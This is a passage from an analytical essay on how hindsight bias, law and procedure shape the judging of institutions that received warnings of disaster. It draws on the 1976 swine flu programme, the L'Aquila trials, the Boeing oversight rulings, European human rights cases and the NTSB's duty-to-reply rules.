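Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. One, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and the other two failed. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though they found a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a good deal, and short passages about obscure events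 may be a poor guide to how people judge a disaster.

### A flood judged before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, used a task closer to a court's work. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year to employ an operator through the winter, who would raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost about $1 million. Under Learned Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year, and the recording included an instruction to use that threshold.

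Twenty-five participants acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and 24 per cent chose to. The other 51 acted as jurors. They heard that the city had not hired anyone, that a barge and ice had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and that the river had flooded a bakery. Fifty-seven per cent of them held that the city should have hired the operator. About half of the jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56 per cent found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of the rest.

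The gap alone does not prove that the jurors were wrong, because, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge, people may also have a "foresight bias" that makes them underestimate the probability of anything that has not happened yet. In this case, however, the evidence supports the committee. Witnesses said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and even then had stayed below the height of the new bridge. If a flood needed both high water and something to block the bridge, its probability was below the 10 per cent threshold.

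The participants were students who decided alone, and the jurors were not told about the plaintiff's burden of proof. Knowing about it might have made them more lenient. But Bigus and Georgiou cite further studies in which people who knew of a bad outcome judged it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski warn that if courts reliably err in this direction, institutions will spend more on precautions than the risks justify.

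Careful questioning may remove some of the hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes experiments in which participants who knew what had happened first gave it an average probability of 58.85 per cent. When the researchers then asked the same people to judge it in foresight, the average fell to 49.22 per cent, a drop about as large as the usual bias. So people can to some extent tell the two questions apart, at least when they have to answer both. An inquiry could ask its members to write down separately how likely the disaster looks now and how likely it looked from the documents of the time.

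### The warnings that came to nothing

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, and investigators then search the files for anyone who foresaw what happened. They will often find someone, even if the warnings were worthless. Suppose that 40 people write to an agency about possible dangers, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of mentioning any particular hazard, whether or not it is real. The chance that at least one of them mentioned the hazard that later caused a disaster is

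1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.87

Investigators would then find a warning before 87 per cent of disasters, although nobody had known anything.

A single disaster is a poor measure of how well an institution handles warnings, even when the warnings are informative. The invented figures below compare two agencies over ten years.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
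| Warnings that were true | 10 | 10 |
| True warnings acted on | 9 | 3 |
| False warnings acted on | 100 | 100 |
| Disasters after an ignored warning | 1 | 7 |

Inquiries into A's one disaster and any of B's seven would each find that the agency had ignored a true warning. Only someone who counted all 1,000 warnings could tell that A was much better at sorting them.

A fair test of an institution's record would therefore include every warning it received over some period, whatever happened next. For each warning, investigators would need to know how probable the predicted harm seemed, what the institution did, and what expense or harm its response caused. They would also need a comparison, such as how another institution handled similar warnings. The effects of the response matter because false alarms hurt people too. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a woman in Carnation,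 Washington, who stood at the edge of her driveway in July 2020 and prepared to face a wall of water because the siren for the Tolt Dam had gone off, though the dam had not failed.

A warning that an institution heeds successfully looks like a false alarm afterwards, because the harm does not occur. And if the harm is expected once in a century, ten years of records will probably contain no true warnings, so investigators cannot score the institution by its hits and misses and can only examine how it reached its decisions.

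The selection argument is weaker when the evidence includes occasions when nothing went wrong, as the Columbia board's count of foam losses did. Before Challenger's last launch, managers themselves selected by outcome when they left flights with undamaged O-rings out of their comparison.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In 1976 the United States government acted promptly on a warning of a rare, severe harm, and the harm did not occur. That February, laboratories identified an unfamiliar influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, which caused the worst known influenza pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities.

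*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account, since David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). On 10 March 1976 the government's advisory committee on immunisation concluded that a pandemic was possible. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the influenza season. One member thought the government should stockpile the vaccine without giving it to anyone. The committee was in a hurry because manufacturers, who grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the year's production. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, they could not start again for several months.

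Three days later a memo offered the health secretary four options:

- leave vaccination to the market
- vaccinate the whole population through a federal programme run with the states
- buy vaccine only for groups the federal government already served, such as soldiers and people on Medicare
- run a programme without the states

Sencer recommended vaccinating everyone and argued in the memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford consulted a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and announced the $137 million programme before the end of March.

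Children did not respond to a single dose in the first trials, and, according to the CDC's *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, the virus grew poorly in eggs. The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to protect them against claims for adverse reactions. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. By December doctors had reported an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

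Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* reports that about 450 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination, which fits the CDC's estimate of one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. More than 30 of them died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*. The higher figure of 58 deaths in US Deadly Events' *Guillain-Barré syndrome outbreak, some blamed on swine flu vaccine* covers more than 1,100 cases nationwide, about half of them in unvaccinated people. The pandemic never arrived. A *New York Times* opinion article called the programme a "fiasco", and the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

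### Wrong, or only unlucky?

Califano also commissioned a study of how officials had made the decision. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) rejected the popular suspicion that the programme was party politics and found that Ford had wanted to protect public health. But they found serious faults in the decision. Specialists had been overconfident in theories "spun from meagre evidence". Officials had committed themselves early to "deciding more than had to be decided" and had handled uncertainty in a way that left them unprepared to reconsider.

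Even a small chance of a pandemic could have justified the spending. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. If the chance of a pandemic was 1 per cent, the programme would have saved 250 lives on average, at about $550,000 each. Nobody knew in March about the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the 30 or so deaths from it would have offset only about an eighth of that benefit. By this reckoning, the officials who ordered the vaccine made a reasonable decision, even though no pandemic came.

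Ordering the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, however, and only the first was urgent in March. By October officials had seven months of further evidence, and nobody had found the virus spreading. Suppose they had begun with a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic, and that a coming pandemic would have had a 70 per cent chance of showing itself by then. The probability should have fallen to about 3 per cent:

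(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 0.032

That might still have justified vaccinating people at high risk, but the case for vaccinating every healthy adult had become considerably weaker.

Sencer and Millar have two good replies. First, an outbreak at an army camp in April 1918 preceded widespread illness by several months, so a quiet summer was less reassuring than it seems. Second, officials feared that the disease would spread faster than they could vaccinate. The programme's pace supports that fear. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate it would have needed most of a year to reach all of the roughly 215 million Americans. A stockpile alone might have come too late for many of them.

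These replies justify starting some vaccinations before the virus spread, but they do not explain why officials failed to decide in advance what evidence would make them slow down or stop. Although Sencer and Millar argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, even they call the decision to begin immunisation "worthy of serious question and debate". The fairest verdict is that making the vaccine was right but unlucky, and that committing to vaccinate everyone without planning when to reconsider was a mistake. That commitment would have been a mistake even if the pandemic had come, though hardly anyone would have noticed.

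### Why people keep warnings to themselves

Sencer lost his job after a false alarm, and anyone considering a warning can expect similar treatment. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten experiments on the fear of such treatment, with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who believed there was a 5 per cent chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Half would have to give the warning under their own names, while the others could give it anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group.

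Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so most people probably leaned towards warning either way, and nobody's real reputation was at stake. A more informative experiment varied the probability of harm. Participants imagined either a storm with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or one with a 99 per cent chance of killing a million. The expected deaths are about the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of their monthly income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. Elected local officials and AI researchers showed similar concerns about unlikely risks. They had some reason to worry, because in a further experiment judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified if the harm had not occurred.

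A real expert may have even less to gain from speaking out. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of fears about the particle collider at CERN, describes what could happen to a physicist who has private doubts and voices them. If the machine runs safely, colleagues will laugh. If the warning stops the experiment, nobody can ever show that the doubts were right, and the physicist gets the blame for ruining it. If the experiment ends in catastrophe, the physicist will be proved right but won't live long enough to benefit.

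The experts best placed to see a rare danger could lose their reputations if they raise a false alarm, so there may be too many warnings about familiar dangers and too few about rare ones. This weakens the defence that an institution was overwhelmed by warnings. An institution that ridicules or dismisses people whose warnings come to nothing also cannot treat a lack of warnings as evidence of safety.

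Still, recipients sometimes have good reason to tire of false alarms. A comment on the essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* describes a shepherd for whom a wolf attack would be 100 times as bad as a warning, while for the neighbours who come running the ratio is only 10 to 1. A twentieth false alarm may then be worthwhile for the shepherd but not for the neighbours. Warner and recipient can agree on the probability and still reasonably disagree about whether to act, which is one more reason for a warner to state the probability openly. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability. Caviola and colleagues also found that people blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said how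 likely the harm was.

### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Officials who fear blame for a false alarm may be tempted to tell the public there is nothing to worry about. Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, met there on 31 March 2009. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

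The L'Aquila defendants were charged with assessing the earthquake risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public (Eos). The charges covered 29 of the deaths. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis, then deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake (Live Science, *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*). In his written reasons, the trial judge held that the scientists had taken part uncritically in a "media operation", according to Physics World. Many people nevertheless thought the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, call the verdict a likely case of hindsight bias, in which the court thought the group should have known more than it could have known.

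In November 2014 appeal judges acquitted the six scientists but only reduced the sentence of the official, De Bernardinis, to two years. They cleared him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Cartlidge (2015) reported in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* that Italy's Supreme Court upheld both results a year later.

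This distinction is sound, and it does not depend on hindsight. Nobody could have predicted the earthquake, so the scientists had no duty to announce one. For the same reason, nobody had grounds to tell residents they were safe. The reassurance would have been just as unfounded if the tremors had died away, though no one would then have prosecuted De Bernardinis for it. The earthquake matters to the question of harm, because some of the people who died might otherwise have spent the night outside.

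An official who offers reassurance may talk people out of precautions they might have taken if the official had said nothing. A reassurance therefore needs evidence at least as much as a warning does. When the evidence is poor, an official can say that a large earthquake is unlikely but possible, and tell people which buildings would be most dangerous.

### Judging the decision by its record

One way to account for these objections is to judge a decision by what the institution knew or could readily have found out, and by the reasons it recorded at the time. The 9/11 Commission, also wary of hindsight, relied heavily on such records.

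It is still reasonable to suspect an institution after a disaster and to open an inquiry. Suppose that 90 per cent of the companies in an industry are careful and each run a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, while the rest are careless and each run a 1 in 100 chance. If one of these companies has a disaster, there is about a 92 per cent chance that it was careless. But once investigators have read the files and found out whether the company was careful, the disaster adds little evidence on that question, and counting it again would be unfair.

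Documents from the time are also better evidence than memories. Fischhoff mentions a study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This is a reason to be cautious about what TEPCO's engineers told the court they had expected in 2008. The paper they showed other operators that year does not have this problem, nor does the email about foam that Linda Ham wrote while Columbia was still in orbit.

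An institution could try to exploit the standard by keeping no records, or by recording reasons written to protect itself. Keeping no records should fail because a recipient has a duty to record a warning and answer it, so a missing reason is itself a fault. Self-protective reasons are harder to catch, but investigators can check whether the stated reason matches what the institution did and whether anyone tested it. Even an honest reason falls short if nobody tested it, as happened with the FAA analysts' reason for doubting a suicide hijacking.

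Judging decisions in this way also means criticising institutions that were merely lucky. NASA's reasoning about O-rings was as poor when a shuttle landed safely as when Challenger was lost. Regulators or auditors could apply the standard without waiting for a disaster, by drawing a random sample of the warnings an institution dismissed each year and reading the reasons it gave. Reviewers would usually not know which warnings were true, so they would be protected from hindsight, and the sample would include the false alarms that inquiries leave out.

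## What the law requires of an institution that has been warned

Courts also judge institutions by what they knew or should have found out about a danger, and they can award damages. They apply this test in negligence law, which covers carelessness that injures other people; in company law, which covers what directors owe their company; and in human rights law, which covers what a state owes the people it governs. The three fields differ on how badly the recipient of a warning must have behaved to be held liable.

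### A duty to be able to hear

In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia heading north, each towing three barges of coal. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a harbour of refuge, around midnight on 8 March. A gale caught them the next day near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow sank on 10 March, after the crews had got off.

The government had broadcast forecasts from Arlington, Virginia, on the morning and evening of 8 March. Four other tugs with similar tows had left at about the same time, and all took shelter. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), heard from three of their captains and concluded that these three had gone in because of the radio reports. The Hooper and the Montrose had only their captains' own radios, one of them home-made, and neither worked properly. The captain of the Montrose admitted that he "certainly"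 would have gone in if he had received the reports.

Coxe found that the two captains had not navigated carelessly, given what they knew. He held the owner at fault for not supplying radios, with which they would have learned more. He based the duty to supply radios largely on custom, since one witness had testified that 90 per cent of coastal tugs carried one.

Learned Hand, who wrote the Hand formula 15 years later, upheld the tug owner's liability on appeal but read the evidence differently. In his 1932 opinion, which appears in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, he found no general custom of carrying radios, because only one company routinely equipped its tugs with them. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires. A radio was cheap and fairly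 reliable, and it let a tug's crew learn of dangers they could not learn of in any other way. By this reasoning, Lord Mersey should not have excused the Titanic's captain merely because other skilled captains also kept up their speed near ice.

A judge who overrules a whole industry after an accident may be relying on hindsight. Hand had a good answer, because four captains had taken shelter before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. The forecast a radio would have picked up that evening was quite mild. It predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong", which Hand admitted "scarcely foretold" the gale, but he thought it enough to send a prudent captain into harbour. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply the case to AI developers, but they describe going without a radio as common practice, and neither judge found that it was.

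A warning addressed to a whole trade can also count against one of its members. In 1976 a shower door made of ordinary glass shattered in a New York apartment and badly cut the tenant, Vincent Trimarco. An intermediate court held that the landlord had no duty to replace the door unless a tenant had complained or a similar accident had happened in the building. New York's highest court disagreed in 1982. It held that a jury could find the landlord negligent on evidence that safety organisations and federal agencies had published warnings about plain glass in bathrooms, and that landlords had for years fitted safety glass when they replaced shower doors. The court still ordered a new trial, because the jury had also heard about a statute that did not apply.

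### Directors who never hear

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors since a 1996 decision about the health-care company Caremark. In *Stone v Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of the bank AmSouth after it paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim because the bank had a reasonable reporting system. It said directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system", or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job.

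These two kinds of liability roughly match failing to imagine a harm and failing to credit a warning. A board without a reporting system may never think of a danger that its own staff know well. A board that ignores a red flag, the courts' term for a clear sign of trouble, has either given a warning too little weight or believed it and done nothing. Delaware's judges treat both responses to a warning alike, provided the directors consciously disregarded their duty.

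The court applied the rule to a safety failure in *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019). Listeria had contaminated the plants of Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. Managers had received reports of listeria for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court answered that this did not show any effort by the board itself. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's holding that one can infer bad faith when a board makes "no efforts" to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business.

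Boeing's shareholders relied on that ruling after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software relying on a single faulty sensor had pushed the aircraft's nose down. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety from the aircraft's development until regulators grounded it. A former director had remarked that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The red flag was the first crash, which the directors allegedly treated as a publicity problem rather than a reason to question whether the aircraft was safe.

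In the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings, the judges decided only whether the allegations, if true, were enough for a case, so neither ruling established that any director was at fault. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety. The money went to the company because directors owe their duty to it and its shareholders. Zurn acknowledged that treating Boeing as a victim might seem callous. Passengers' families have to sue under other laws, so the Caremark rule protects the public only where harming the public also harms the company.

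### A board with dozens of red flags

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries to eight people. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again. But this time the board had been hearing about safety at every meeting, and its new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports they considered red flags.

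In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) dismissed the shareholders' claims. Directors must act on a red flag only when the need to act is "so clear that to ignore it implies a conscious disregard of duty", and the warning must concern something similar to what went wrong. Reports about loose debris in aircraft or uncontrolled tools were not warnings about missing bolts. Reports about an inexperienced workforce described a business risk, which directors may weigh as they see fit, rather than a breach of the law. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented the defendants, note that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means the shareholders cannot bring the same claims again.

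The ruling sensibly protects directors who ask for bad news, because boards would have a reason to request fewer candid reports if each one could later serve as evidence of disloyalty. But some of the reports deserved harder questions. Workers had been certifying unfinished steps as complete, and in 2023 managers told the board that the rate of false certifications had not fallen since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet" brought meaningful improvement. Zurn treated this as a problem that managers were working on. The directors also learned that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing formal notices about compliance. The shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors what the notices were about, but a careful director would have asked.

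Delaware directors, however, are not liable under Caremark even for gross negligence, so even a flawed response to a warning usually protects them. By that standard, the TEPCO executive who referred the 15.7-metre tsunami calculation for further study would probably not be liable. The distinction between business risk and legal risk also limits the duty when a danger is new. If legislators have not yet regulated the danger, a board that learns of it and decides to accept the risk will rarely have broken any law.

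### What a state ought to have known

The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights as requiring states to protect people from some dangers. The leading case concerned a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Police received a series of reports about the teacher's behaviour, but in March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father.

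In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if two things are true:

- Its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person.
- They failed to take measures within their powers that could reasonably have avoided it.

The Court found that the police had not breached this duty, because nothing they knew pointed clearly enough to a deadly attack. It also said the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. But it rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach it. A state can therefore be responsible for an honest but unreasonable failure that would not make a Delaware director liable.

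*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) extended the duty to a hazardous site. Families had built slum housing around a municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. In May 1991 experts appointed by a local court reported that nobody had taken measures against an explosion of methane from the rotting waste. The district council challenged the report instead of acting on it. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and a landslide of refuse buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of Maşallah Öneryıldız's relatives.

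The Turkish government pointed out that the residents had built their homes illegally. The Court replied that officials had tolerated the settlement for years and had not told the residents about the danger. The authorities had known of the risk at least since they received the report, and a gas-extraction system would have been effective without taking too much of the state's resources. The Court also found the criminal proceedings inadequate, since two mayors had received suspended fines worth less than 10 euros each.

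The explosion came almost two years after the experts reported, so a risk can be "immediate" even if disaster is not about to happen. The gas was already accumulating beside people's homes, and nobody could say when it would ignite. This reading suits a continuing danger better than the Tokyo High Court's emphasis on urgency in the TEPCO shareholders' case. The victims also needed only to belong to an identifiable group, such as the people living around the tip, even if the authorities could not have named them beforehand.

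Mudslides are harder to prevent than explosions at a rubbish tip, and the Court takes that into account. In August 1999 a mudslide damaged the dam that protected Tyrnauz, a town in the Russian Caucasus. The state institute that monitored such hazards asked for repairs. The following January it warned the regional government that the coming season would be dangerous, and proposed observation posts to alert the town. Officials provided no money for either measure. Mudslides in July 2000 killed at least eight people, including Vladimir Budayev, who died after the first mudslide had subsided and residents had begun returning home.

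In *Budayeva and Others v Russia* (2008), the Court gave the authorities more latitude because the hazard was natural, but still found a breach of the right to life. Officials had received specific warnings about a recurring hazard in an inhabited place, and the government could not explain why they had done nothing. The Court rejected the residents' claims for their destroyed property because it was unclear whether a repaired dam would have held back such exceptional mudslides, and an alarm would not have saved the buildings. An alarm could have saved people, though, and would have cost less than repairing the dam.

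### When a government may choose to do nothing

American law often prevents courts from deciding whether an institution should have acted on a warning. The Army Corps of Engineers dug the Mississippi River–Gulf Outlet, a shipping channel east of New Orleans, and for decades left long stretches of its banks unprotected against erosion. The channel grew to roughly three times its intended width, which exposed a nearby levee to larger waves. The levee failed during Hurricane Katrina. In 2009 federal judge Stanwood Duval found that the Corps had long known of the danger and had been negligent, and he awarded about $720,000 to a small group of plaintiffs. He had already dismissed claims over the floodwalls along the city's drainage canals, because a 1928 statute protects the federal government from liability for floodwater damage.

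A federal appeals court upheld the 2009 award in March 2012, but the same judges reversed themselves that September. They relied on an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, the statute under which people can sue the government for negligence. The exception covers decisions that involve judgement and could rest on policy. By the late 1960s, the Corps had recognised the benefits of protecting the banks, but it had also considered raising the levees and dredging. The judges held that the exception protects this kind of choice, even if the Corps chose badly.

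The exception exists for a sound reason. An agency with a limited budget has to neglect some hazards, and a judge who sees only the one that caused a disaster cannot easily say which other project should have gone without money. But the exception gives the most protection to an agency that weighs a warning against other priorities and does nothing. It is easier to sue over an engineer's accidental breach of a fixed safety rule. This is often morally backwards, because people who believe a warning and do nothing have chosen to risk the harm. Immunity stops a court from awarding damages, but an official inquiry or a legislature can still decide whether the agency ignored a duty.

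### Proving that the warning would have mattered

A claimant who overcomes immunity must usually prove that the harm would probably not have occurred if the institution had acted properly. The T.J. Hooper's owner lost on this point because both captains had admitted that they would have acted differently if they had received the weather reports. For most rare disasters, nobody can give such testimony. Property owners near New Orleans sued the government for taking their property by flooding it, and won at first. In 2018 an appeals court reversed the decision because the owners had not compared the flood with what would have happened if the government had built neither the channel nor the levees. Evacuees' claims against the Japanese state over Fukushima failed because, even if the state had ordered sea defences to be built, they might not have kept the tsunami out.

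This requirement leaves a large gap. Suppose a precaution would prevent 40 of every 100 disasters of some kind, and 100 institutions omit it and suffer the disaster. Each claimant can show only a 40 per cent chance that the precaution would have helped. If nothing distinguishes the cases, every claimant loses, although the institutions' carelessness caused 40 disasters. The European Court uses a more generous test in human rights cases. In *E. and Others v United Kingdom* (2002), which concerned social workers who failed to protect children from abuse, it asked whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. A precaution with a 40 per cent chance of success should generally meet that test.

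Several institutions may also have received the same warning. A city council, a district council and several government departments shared responsibility for the rubbish tip at Ümraniye, but the case at the European Court of Human Rights was against Turkey, so the state could not avoid liability by showing that one authority had relied on another. In the T.J. Hooper case, the owner of the barges shared the loss because the barges had been unfit for the sea. These approaches work when the court has before it all the responsible parties, or a state that answers for them.

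Climate change is a much harder case, because every state contributes to it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held unanimously in an advisory opinion that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty exists under customary international law, in addition to states' treaty obligations. Due diligence requires serious effort, but not a guaranteed result. The standard is stringent, and what a state must do depends on its capabilities and the best available science. Scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions.

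The judges also rejected the argument that no state can be responsible because many have contributed. Each state is responsible for its own failure to take appropriate measures, including failure to regulate private companies. A state that wants compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's breach and its own loss, which will often be difficult. The opinion is not binding. Because it concerns a danger on which scientists overwhelmingly agree, it gives less guidance on warnings that competent experts dispute, although its treatment of uncertainty suggests that dispute alone does not justify waiting.

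### Whether it pays not to ask

If liability depends on what an institution knew, its managers have a reason to avoid learning of dangers. In the cricket case, for example, Lord Porter remarked that a club is in a stronger position if a small risk never occurred to anyone.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a company's product has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm to other people. A $200,000 study would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $10 million. A company that commissions the study and fixes any flaw it finds will spend $400,000 on average. If courts held it liable only for flaws it knew about, it could save that money by skipping the study, which would expose the public to an expected loss of $20 million.

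Judges can remove this advantage by holding the company liable for what it ought to have known. The company would then face $20 million in expected damages for skipping the study. Even if victims had only a 1 in 10 chance of proving their case, expected damages would be $2 million, five times the average cost of doing the study and fixing any flaw it found. The table shows how far each body of law adopts this rule.

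| Body of law | The recipient never heard of the danger | The recipient heard and responded badly |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liable if a reasonable recipient would have found out | Liable if the response was unreasonable |
| Delaware company law | Directors liable if they made no good-faith effort to stay informed | Directors liable if they consciously disregarded a clear red flag |
| European human rights law | State liable if its authorities ought to have known | State liable if they failed to take reasonable measures |

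Some laws require actual knowledge, and courts have developed the doctrine of wilful blindness for such cases. In *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a Hong Kong company that had copied a French manufacturer's deep fryer. The company hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any American patents but did not tell him it had copied the fryer, and he found no infringement. The Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, and it treated the company as though it had known about the patent. An institution that responds to a warning by commissioning a study but withholds the information that prompted the warning would be in a similar position.

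Wilful blindness covers only a small part of the problem, because most recipients who fail to ask have not concluded that the danger is probably real. TEPCO's chairman did not ask why some people expected a 14-metre tsunami, but there is little evidence that he thought one highly likely, and staying silent in a meeting is hardly a deliberate step. Especially when a risk is rare, a recipient can honestly believe that a warning is probably false and still have good reason to look into it. "Ought to have known" covers such a recipient, so it is the more important of the two answers.

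Neither doctrine works well if the harm would exceed everything the company owns. If the company in the example had only $50 million, its expected damages for skipping the study would fall from $20 million to $1 million. If victims also had only a 1 in 10 chance of proving their case, expected damages would fall to $100,000. That is a quarter of the average cost of doing the study and fixing any flaw it finds, so skipping the study would again be cheaper. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the study before the company sells the product, when the company still has the money to pay for it.

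## Procedures that oblige an institution to answer a warning

Courts usually consider an ignored warning only after somebody has been harmed. Some governments also try to keep warnings from being ignored by requiring the recipient to reply within a fixed time, rehearse the disaster or let outsiders examine its plans. Each procedure suits some failures better than others. For example, a duty to reply doesn't help when nobody has imagined the harm, because there is no warning to answer.

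### A reply within 90 days

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and operators. It cannot order anyone to adopt them, but Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of transportation to give a written answer within 90 days to each recommendation the Board sends to the secretary. The answer must state whether the secretary intends to adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse. It must also include a timetable for any adoption and detailed reasons for any refusal. The Board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free database.

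*U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026) replaced internal rules from 1994. It shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. Each agency in the department must appoint a liaison officer, meet the NTSB at least quarterly and report serious disagreements to the department's leaders. The statute lets the secretary "refuse" a recommendation, but the order directs agencies to "identify barriers" to adoption. The difference matters because an agency that cites a barrier may accept both the danger and the remedy, while one that thinks a recommendation is mistaken disputes one or the other. The order also calls for a reply on the merits, so a candid agency can still state whether it disagrees or faces a barrier.

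A duty to reply addresses both the failure to believe a warning and the failure to act on it, because the recipient has to commit itself to a reason that others can check. Its effect on safety is harder to establish. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008, and in 2017 the Board still put the rate above 80 per cent, according to FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*. In 2025 it closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

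Journalists investigating particular regulators found a worse record. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly a quarter of the recommendations made to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over 25 years ended in unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The NTSB was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of the 187 still open. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's count that the railway regulator had acted on only 5 of 81. None of these figures shows what the recipients would have done without a duty to reply.

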